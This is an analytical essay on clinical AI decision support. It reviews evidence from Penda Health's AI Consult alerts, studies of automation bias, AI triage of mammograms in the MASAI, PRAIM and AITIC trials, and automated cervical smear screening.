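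Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced the button in January 2025. Whenever a clinician leaves one of five fields in the record (main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the software sends the model everything she has entered so far. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

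- Green means no concerns. A tick appears.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and she has to view and acknowledge it before she can continue. She can still leave her decision unchanged.

The clinician still handles every case. Unlike the rule for knee scans, the system shows every possible problem it detects and varies only how strongly it interrupts.

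Penda tried a version with only red pop-ups, but it had no way to flag the many problems of moderate importance. Penda added the green tick later because, without it, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming. Penda set the boundaries between colours by giving the model written instructions and examples. For instance, missing vital signs count as red, but Penda relaxed the rule for incomplete patient histories because that rule produced too many pop-ups.

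The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits handled by 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits handled by 49 who did not. These add up to 39,579 visits, but the abstract gives 39,849. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group they came from. The table covers March and April 2025, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

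| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The raters saw only the notes, so part of this improvement may be better note-taking. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't record the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Fuller notes affect the ratings of history-taking most, but they can also make the same diagnosis look better justified.

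The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Because they didn't know which group each visit was in, their disagreement would tend to obscure a real difference rather than create a false one, but it makes the absolute error rates uncertain. Ratings of the same kind of notes by two OpenAI models generally showed larger benefits, such as a 19% to 22% reduction in treatment errors. Models from the same company may give higher ratings to the kind of note that the tool encourages. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the authors.

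Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group reported that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

### How clinicians responded to the colours

At the start of the study, about 45% of visits in the AI group had at least one red on the first check. Penda tracked how many visits still had a red at the end, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software also checked the notes of clinicians without the tool but hid the results, so Penda could calculate the same rate for that group.

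In the first weeks, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the pop-ups changed very little. Clinicians had to acknowledge the warnings, but that evidently wasn't enough to make them act on them. Penda then made the tool faster, sent colleagues to coach clinicians and showed each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate dropped to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group.

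By the end, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have had good reasons to accept every alert, or they may have stopped questioning them. The rate would be the same either way, and a clinic that rewards clinicians for lowering it also rewards them for following wrong alerts.

The colours did carry information, according to the physician raters. This table gives the share of visits with an error by the last colour that the tool assigned:

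| Type of error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colour did not help identify errors in the choice of tests. For treatment, a third of the visits with a green tick still had an error, so a clinician who takes green to mean "correct" will often be wrong. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that more than half of the visits ended yellow for treatment. If so, most of the treatment errors were in yellow visits, where clinicians were free to ignore the advice.

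Red alerts can help only if the clinician sees them. One patient in each group died after a visit in which the model raised several red alerts. In the group without the tool, the software hid the alerts by design. In the AI group, the patient was an infant with low oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the pop-ups weren't yet working reliably.

### A trial of patient outcomes

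A later trial tested whether the tool helps patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

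Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio favoured the tool, at 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. If a clinic like that has more failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is.

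The trial doesn't establish a benefit, though a small one is still possible. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she referred a child to a specialist whom she would have sent home if the tool hadn't warned her. A few such cases per 1,000 patients would fit within that range.

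As in the first study, the notes were better with the tool. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate (odds ratios about 1.7 for each). The share of patients who received the right antibiotic treatment didn't change measurably. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the first study may have come from the intensive coaching or the early, slow version of the software.

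An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in 284 cases. At most 42 of the 716 unjustified responses could have come from following unsafe advice, so the usual problem was probably clinicians failing to act on sound alerts.

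This is the opposite of automation bias. It also differs from the response to the 2024 version, where clinicians adopted harmful advice surprisingly often. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, while Penda had coached clinicians heavily in the earlier study. How people respond to an alert therefore depends a great deal on how the clinic introduces it, and the alerts' accuracy won't predict it.

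### Is wrong advice worse when it comes from a machine?

Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's advice, and that group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose advice was free of errors.

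According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model. If the errors had no effect on the other 30%, the drop among those who consulted it was about 20 points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a wrong laboratory result or hears a wrong opinion from a colleague will also do worse. The trial's design supports their objection, because both groups received advice from the same model and only the correctness of the advice differed. To show that people trust machines too much, a study would have to give a third group the same wrong advice and attribute it to a colleague.

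The comparison with error-free advice also makes the harm look larger than a comparison with no advice would. Suppose physicians would score 75 alone, 82 with right advice and 68 with wrong advice (invented figures). The gap between the two kinds of advice is 14 points, but wrong advice lowers the score by only seven. Wrong advice can still do real damage compared with no advice. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that it dropped to 61.7% with a systematically biased model.

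For a hospital, the amount of harm from wrong advice matters more than what the effect is called, but the remedy depends on the cause. If doctors defer to machines in particular, training them to be more sceptical of AI could help. If they defer to any plausible wrong information, whatever its source, it makes more sense to improve the advice or to withhold it when it is likely to be wrong.

Adding an explanation to the advice does not reliably solve the problem. In Jabbour's study, explanations raised accuracy with the biased model from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, concludes that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations. Designs that put the evidence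 one level below the prediction face the same risk if the evidence mainly makes the prediction more persuasive.

Time pressure adds to the difficulty. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI help improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors larger. A check that works in a quiet laboratory may therefore work less well in a busy clinic. A tier with a weak check can do more harm than good.

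### Who judges first

An interface can prompt the clinician for her own judgement before it shows the AI's. This gives her an answer to compare with the prediction and records what she thought before any advice could influence her. The knee experiment showed the scan and the AI's diagnosis together, whereas AI Consult shows its advice only after the clinician has written something down.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists the AI's advice from the start with showing it after they had recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first thus seems to make people rely on advice less without helping them choose which advice to follow.

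Whether that is an improvement depends on the model and the clinicians. In the knee experiment, the AI's advice corrected about six answers for every one it made wrong. If judging first had made clinicians ignore a quarter of the advice that changed their answers, right or wrong, it would have prevented 33 errors and lost 208 corrections. Judging first makes more sense for specialists, because the advice corrected only 40 of their answers and made 14 wrong. It is also useful in a trial, because the first answers show how well people would have done alone.

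The unheeded alerts in Nairobi fit this pattern, although Agweyu's trial didn't test the effect of order. To follow an alert, clinicians who had written down a diagnosis and perhaps explained it to the patient would have had to admit a change of mind. If users have to enter their own judgement before seeing a tool's advice, the advice may need to appear before anyone has acted on that judgement.

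### When automation fails

Research outside medicine offers a more general explanation of why people check automation poorly. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. With more automation, people performed better when it worked but worse when it failed, and they were less aware of what was going on. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

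The knee experiment shows the same trade-off in medicine. AI help made clinicians more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This implies that the quickest levels of a tiered design have a hidden drawback. A pathologist who usually accepts the overall percentage will save time on most slides, but she may be less prepared for the slide where she needs to work at the level of individual cells.

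Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the trade-off applies to complex work. They tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Many earlier experiments used simplified tasks and participants with little training, while professionals can rely on procedures, colleagues and years of experience. However, experiments with professional crews are usually small, so they can easily miss a real effect.

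Medicine has features of both settings. Clinicians are experts, but reading scan after scan with an AI suggestion on each is closer to a repetitive laboratory task than to running a power plant. In the knee experiment, the AI misled specialists too, though less often than non-specialists. Expertise therefore may not remove the problem, and the size of the effect in hospitals may differ from that in student experiments.

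### Loss of skill

All these designs rely on clinicians who can do the task themselves, at least for the cases the model gets wrong. If they practise less, they may lose that ability. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern about AI Consult, but their trial didn't measure it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths, comparing only examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop, but the drop was large and appeared within months.

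In Nairobi, by contrast, the share of visits in the AI group that started with a red alert dropped from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool could point them out. The results may differ because the colonoscopy software helps doctors while they search, whereas AI Consult responds to work the clinician has already done.

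But the clinicians in Nairobi still had the tool when Korom and colleagues measured their progress. They may have learned to practise better medicine, or only to write notes that don't trigger a pop-up, and either change could fade once the alerts stop. Penda could test this fairly easily, because its software can already check notes without showing the results. It could hide the alerts on randomly chosen shifts, count the notes the software rates red, and have physicians rate both the notes and the care patients received.

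## Sorting mammograms by risk score: the MASAI trial

An AI system can influence how many clinicians read a case as well as what they see. In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), although the great majority of women screened are healthy. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. It enrolled more than 100,000 Swedish women, and its final results appeared in January 2026.

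### Two readers and the cancers they miss

In double reading, two radiologists each judge the mammogram. If it looks suspicious, they can recall the woman (call her back for further tests), but difficult cases go to a consensus meeting first. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, report on 15,356 German women in whom two radiologists and an AI system together found 115 breast cancers. The average radiologist alone found 76.5% of these, and two together found 91.3%.

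Those percentages leave out cancers that everybody missed. Some of these are later found as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. The rest were invisible then or had not yet developed.

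A trial that uses fewer readers per mammogram therefore has to wait for interval cancers to appear. If single reading missed more tumours, the number found at screening would not show how many, but some of the missed tumours would be diagnosed as interval cancers over the next two years. This is why MASAI used the interval cancer rate as its main outcome.

### How the trial sorted mammograms

The exact protocol is in an earlier report on the trial by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. For women in the AI group, it worked like this:

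1. A commercial program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations should receive each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Radiologists could see the overall score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they switched them on, which the researchers asked them to do at the end of the reading.
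4. The program labelled the riskiest 1% of examinations "10H". Radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologists made the final decision on recall and could refer any difficult case to a consensus meeting.

The program failed to produce a score for 0.7% of the AI group, and those examinations went to ordinary double reading. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's to read.

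This is case routing by cancer risk, which makes sense for placing a second reader, whose main job is to catch cancers the first one missed. Lehnen and colleagues used a version of Transpara that, according to its maker, has the same algorithm as MASAI's. About one in 12 of their examinations with a score of 10 turned out to show cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the others. In standard screening, the second reader therefore spends most of their time on mammograms that are very unlikely to show cancer.

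### Fewer readings and more cancers found

The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the earlier figures on readings and recalls.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
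| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women, which led to 76 more cancer diagnoses and seven more false alarms.

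Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 338/(338 + 82). The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation because the groups had different numbers of known cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

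Chance may account for part of the remaining 65. Many of the others were probably cancers that standard screening would have found one round later, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble. All of these count as successes in the sensitivity figure.

The types of cancer found provide mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (slow-growing cancers still confined to where they started) than the control group, and these are the most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next screening round should be more informative, because if the AI mostly led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in those women.

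### What non-inferiority establishes

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, or about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women at the standard group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000.

The observed ratio of the two rates was 0.88. With 82 and 93 cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

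0.88 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)), or 0.65 to 1.18.

The upper limit of the confidence interval is below 1.20, so the trial met its criterion. An increase of more than 20% in interval cancers is therefore unlikely. The result doesn't show that the two rates are equal or that AI lowers the rate, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

The announcement that ecancer carried nevertheless stated that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than a million women for an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of that size. The announcement also highlighted fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer aggressive types (43 against 59). Both are subsets of the same 175 cases, and each difference could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

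The result was also close. Two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. If both groups had had 93, the limit would have been about 1.33 and the trial would have failed despite identical rates. Because there were so few interval cancers, the AI group needed a somewhat lower rate than the standard group to show that it wasn't much worse.

The whole method has stronger evidence of safety than this one test provides. The trial found more cancers at screening and no sign of an increase in interval cancers, which would be surprising if single reading had missed many tumours. However, the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country with low recall rates. Most of the radiologists were also very experienced, which matters because more than nine in ten mammograms had only one reader.

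### Sorting and marks tested together

Mammograms in the AI group had fewer readers, but those radiologists also saw risk scores and marks on suspicious areas, and were instructed to recall most of the highest-risk women. The trial compared this whole package with standard reading, so it can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the risk scores to create a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists are more reluctant to recall a woman with a low score and look harder at a mammogram with a high one. This deliberately uses the tendency that misled some clinicians in the knee experiment. The radiologists didn't simply follow the scores, though. They recalled only 38.9% of the women labelled 10H, despite the instruction. That rate doesn't show whether they dismissed the right cases.

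The increase in cancers found probably came from the scores and marks, since removing a second reader can't easily explain it. The sorting reduced the number of readings, but it may also have caused radiologists to miss some cancers, and how many is unknown. Suppose the scores and marks added 86 cancers and single reading missed ten that a second reader would have found. The net gain would be 76, the same as if the scores and marks had added 76 and single reading had missed none. In the first case, a programme with enough radiologists could find ten more cancers by giving them the AI's help and keeping two readers for everyone. A third group in the trial, with AI help and full double reading, would have measured this difference.

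The study by Lehnen and colleagues gives some idea of what a single reader could miss. The AI failed to flag 13 of the 115 cancers, and 12 of these were in examinations with scores below 10, which only one radiologist would have read in MASAI. The average radiologist missed about a third of the 13. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Three of those four had scores of 7 or less, and MASAI's readers were shown no AI marks at those scores.

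### Warning readers who pass over a suspicious mammogram

A German study called PRAIM kept both readers and changed only the help they received. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe two functions of its software, Vara:

- The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's list. This applied to 57% of them.
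- For the most suspicious 1.5%, it has a safety net. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If she calls it unsuspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked, and she has to keep or change her decision.

The software does not classify the mammograms in between. The safety net resembles the red alerts at Penda Health but interrupts far less often. In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings, about one for every 117 women. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of the women recalled after a warning had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women.

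Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, which assumes that the second radiologist would also have missed them. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected were correct. If 5% were, radiologists dismissed about 58 cancers that the software had flagged.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). This suggests that AI can raise detection without changing the number of readers. But more than half of the increase came from in situ cancers, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern than in MASAI, where most of the additional cancers were invasive.

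The adjustment also matters a great deal because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. The AI group therefore had more easy cases, and the raw detection rates, at 6.4 and 6.0, were much closer than the adjusted ones. The adjustment corrected for this by accounting for the AI's tag and the pair of readers. Several further checks gave similar results, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

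The radiologists' habit of switching to the old software also shows a risk in letting clinicians choose their level of help. The old software had no safety net, and suspicious examinations were more common among those read in it. In the control group, 3,140 examinations scored high enough for a warning, but radiologists could not see the warnings.

The "normal" tag may have made readers less attentive. Radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the control group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the way radiologists chose their viewer could also explain the difference. But the median reading time was only 16 seconds for a tagged examination, compared with 30 seconds for an examination without an opinion from the software.

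### Leaving the lowest scores unread

If radiologists find so little in the examinations that the software tags as normal, a programme might leave those unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that, had PRAIM done this, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% fewer readings. The calculation counts cancers in the tagged examinations only if radiologists found them, and the study had no data on interval cancers when it was published.

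The Spanish AITIC trial has since tested such a design on current patients. It enrolled 31,301 women and applied two methods to each woman's examination (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). One was standard double reading. In the other, Transpara classified examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. OncoDaily's summary of the same title reports that the AI method used 64% fewer readings and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading.

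The AI method also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%. The trial's margin was 5%, so the method failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. (AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it passed, which can't be right with that margin.)

Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI method missed. Eleven were in examinations that the AI method left unread, so two radiologists with the AI's help missed the other 13. Nine of the 11 were in women examined by tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. The 11 were 4% of all the cancers that either method found. Similarly, four of the 115 cancers in Lehnen and colleagues' study were in examinations that scored 7 or less.

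AITIC can't show how the AI method would affect the interval cancer rate. Each woman's examination was assessed by both methods, so doctors could treat cancers that only standard reading had found. Some of those might have become interval cancers if the AI method had been used alone. Measuring the effect would require a randomised trial in which no radiologist reads one group's low-scoring examinations and researchers follow the women for two years.

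| | MASAI | PRAIM | AITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk examinations | One radiologist | Two, with a "normal" tag | None |
| Highest-risk examinations | Two, with marks | Two, with a warning if a reader passes over the finding | Two, with AI help |
| Comparison | Randomised groups | Groups formed by radiologists' choices | Both methods for every woman |
| Change in readings | −44% | None by design | −64% |
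| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 5.7 and 6.7 | 6.3 and 7.3 |
| Women recalled, without and with AI | 1.9% and 2.1% | 3.8% and 3.7% | 4.8% and 5.5% |
| Interval cancers | Not shown to be worse | Not reported in 2025 | Not measurable |

The rates shouldn't be compared across columns, because the programmes screened women of different ages and had different habits of recall.

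AI can also read every mammogram independently. According to Eisemann and colleagues' summary of the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* instead added AI after the radiologists' decision. If they had decided against a recall but the AI flagged the mammogram, senior readers reviewed it.

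Lehnen and colleagues also used AI as an additional reader. The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, an increase of 9.5%, but sent 61% more cases to consensus meetings. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a slow-growing type. If the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists, the programme would still have found these ten cancers but missed four or five that the two radiologists had found.

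### Fewer readings and time saved

MASAI measured workload by counting readings, which is a poor measure of hours worked. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, added up radiologists' working time at all 16 breast centres in Norway. Reading screening mammograms took only 9% of it, since radiologists also examine recalled women and patients with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve that to 4.5%. The estimate allows a generous one minute per reading, as the median was 25 seconds.

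A recall takes a radiologist about an hour, as long as 60 readings at one minute each. Dropping one reading per woman therefore saves no time if the recall rate rises by 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points. In one of Hovda's scenarios, the recall rate rises from 3.2% to 5.5%, and the extra recalls take more time than the dropped readings save.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate for the two trials:

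| | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Readings saved | 48,444 | 39,834 |
| Hours saved, at one minute each | 807 | 664 |
| Additional recalls | 83 | About 220 |
| Hours added, at one hour each | 83 | About 220 |
| Net hours saved | 724 | About 444 |

Additional recalls use up about a tenth of the reading time saved in MASAI and a third in AITIC. The net saving may be even smaller because the AI removes the easiest readings. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal. At that speed, the readings avoided in AITIC would have taken about 430 hours, and the additional recalls would cancel half of that saving. Some of the recalls led to earlier cancer diagnoses, so the time wasn't wasted, but spending it on recalls doesn't relieve a shortage of radiologists.

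Settling disagreements between readers also takes time. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated using Google's AI as the second reader for 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but cases needing arbitration, a further review to settle a disagreement, rose by 60%. With each arbitration counted as five readings, total reader time fell by 32%.

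### Recalibrating thresholds on live data

Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI at 12 screening sites in London, in a silent deployment that didn't affect patients. They had set its thresholds using older data, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks in 2023, they had to change them because the AI was recalling far too many women:

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
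| Human first reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Human first reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI distinguished suspicious mammograms from harmless ones as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98 on both the old and the new data. But its scores had shifted upwards, so more healthy women scored above the same threshold. Newer equipment may be part of the reason. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those examined on the previous model.

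The Transpara trials show a smaller mismatch. Transpara is designed to give about 10% of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% received that score in MASAI. About 70% should score 7 or less, but in AITIC 63.6% did. A programme that uses MASAI's rule with the same software could therefore send a different share of women to double reading, and that group may include a different share of the cancers.

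The effect of a shift in scores depends on what the threshold controls. If scores shifted upwards in a programme like MASAI and twice as many examinations scored 10, radiologists would do about 7% more readings. Where the AI acts as an independent reader, as in London, the same kind of shift would send many more examinations to arbitration meetings. If scores shifted downwards, some examinations showing cancer would be read by one radiologist instead of two under MASAI's rule, and could go unread by any radiologist under AITIC's.

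A downward shift would also be harder to confirm, because the direct evidence would be missed cancers. The 9,266 examinations in the whole London study led to only 73 cancer diagnoses, too few to detect a modest loss of sensitivity, and any interval cancers would have taken years to appear.

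## Releasing results without review: chest X-rays and cervical smears

The Spanish trial tested leaving low-scoring mammograms unread, but two radiologists still read every examination for comparison, so no woman depended on the software alone. Cervical screening had already gone further in 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a machine that could rule out up to a quarter of cervical smears with no human reading.

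A cervical smear is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb, spread on a glass slide. A trained screener searches it under a microscope for cells that could develop into cancer. Most slides contain none, so the work is repetitive, and a machine that could safely remove the most clearly normal slides would spare screeners a lot of it.

### Smears that nobody had to read

The machine, called AutoPap and later FocalPoint, photographed each slide and scored it for signs of abnormality. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* describes how the machine marked the lowest-scoring slides "no further review" and sorted the others into five ranks for a person to read.

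In 1995 the FDA approved AutoPap only for re-checking slides that people had already screened. When the manufacturer, NeoPath, applied to use it for the first reading, an advisory panel recommended against approval in 1996 and asked for prospective studies comparing it with human review, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath then ran a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms compared with current practice.

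The approval set two limits, which the FDA kept when it extended the approval to a newer type of slide (the text is on PubAnnotation). The machine could exempt at most 25% of the slides it processed successfully from manual review, and it had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. The second review covered only slides that a person had already read, so the 15% rule checked the human screeners' work and provided no information about the exempted slides.

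*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British trial, did examine that quarter. Laboratory staff in Manchester read 48,271 slides twice, once by hand and once with help from FocalPoint or a competing machine. The worse result determined each woman's care, so manual reading could reveal disease that the machine would have missed. FocalPoint marked 22% of its slides "no further review". These slides accounted for 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+, meaning precancerous changes serious enough to treat, or cancer. That is roughly 11 women among some 5,100 slides. For routine screening samples alone, Kitchener and colleagues put the share of detected cases below 1%.

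The slides that people read with the machine's help were a bigger problem. The machine picked out suspicious areas on these slides for the screener to examine. Overall, automation-assisted reading detected 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ than manual reading, and in most of the missed cases the machine had shown the screener the abnormal cells. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing assisted reading but thought that "no further review" could save staff time. The slides exempted from review were the easiest ones by design, so the two results don't fairly compare machine and human. But they do show that a person added to an automated process may miss what the machine finds.

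### How English laboratories controlled the machine

The English screening programme adopted only the "no further review" function. Denton, Nuttall and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation of 'No Further Review' (NFR) using the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler*, set out the rules:

- The manufacturer calibrated the machine on at least 1,000 consecutive slides from the laboratory's own patients and repeated this every month. A new stain or a merger with another laboratory required a new calibration.
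- The machine could exempt no more than 25% of any batch, however many slides scored below the threshold.
- If the exempted share moved by more than five percentage points, the laboratory had to tell the manufacturer and could not report exempted slides as negative until they had resolved the problem.
- The laboratory's lead consultant was responsible for every exempted slide.

Suppose the threshold normally exempts 23% of slides, but 36 slides in a batch of 120 (30%) score below it. The machine exempts the 30 with the lowest scores and sends the other six to a screener. A few extra slides like these are harmless. If they exceed 5% of the last 1,000 slides, the old threshold probably no longer fits the population. The machine then calculates a new threshold but doesn't put it into use by itself.

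The rules also covered changes in who came for screening. Denton and colleagues recall that publicity once brought in a sudden wave of women from a high-risk age group, and they told laboratories to request urgent recalibration if this happened again. Laboratories could not use the machine on slides they took on under short-term contracts to clear another laboratory's backlog, because there was no way to calibrate it for those slides.

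In England, however, a screener still gave a rapid review, or quick look, to every slide that the machine had exempted from full reading. Laboratories recorded every abnormality found this way and used the results to calculate the machine's sensitivity, as they did for human screeners. The review covered every exempted slide, but a quick look misses some disease, so the calculation would overestimate the machine's sensitivity.

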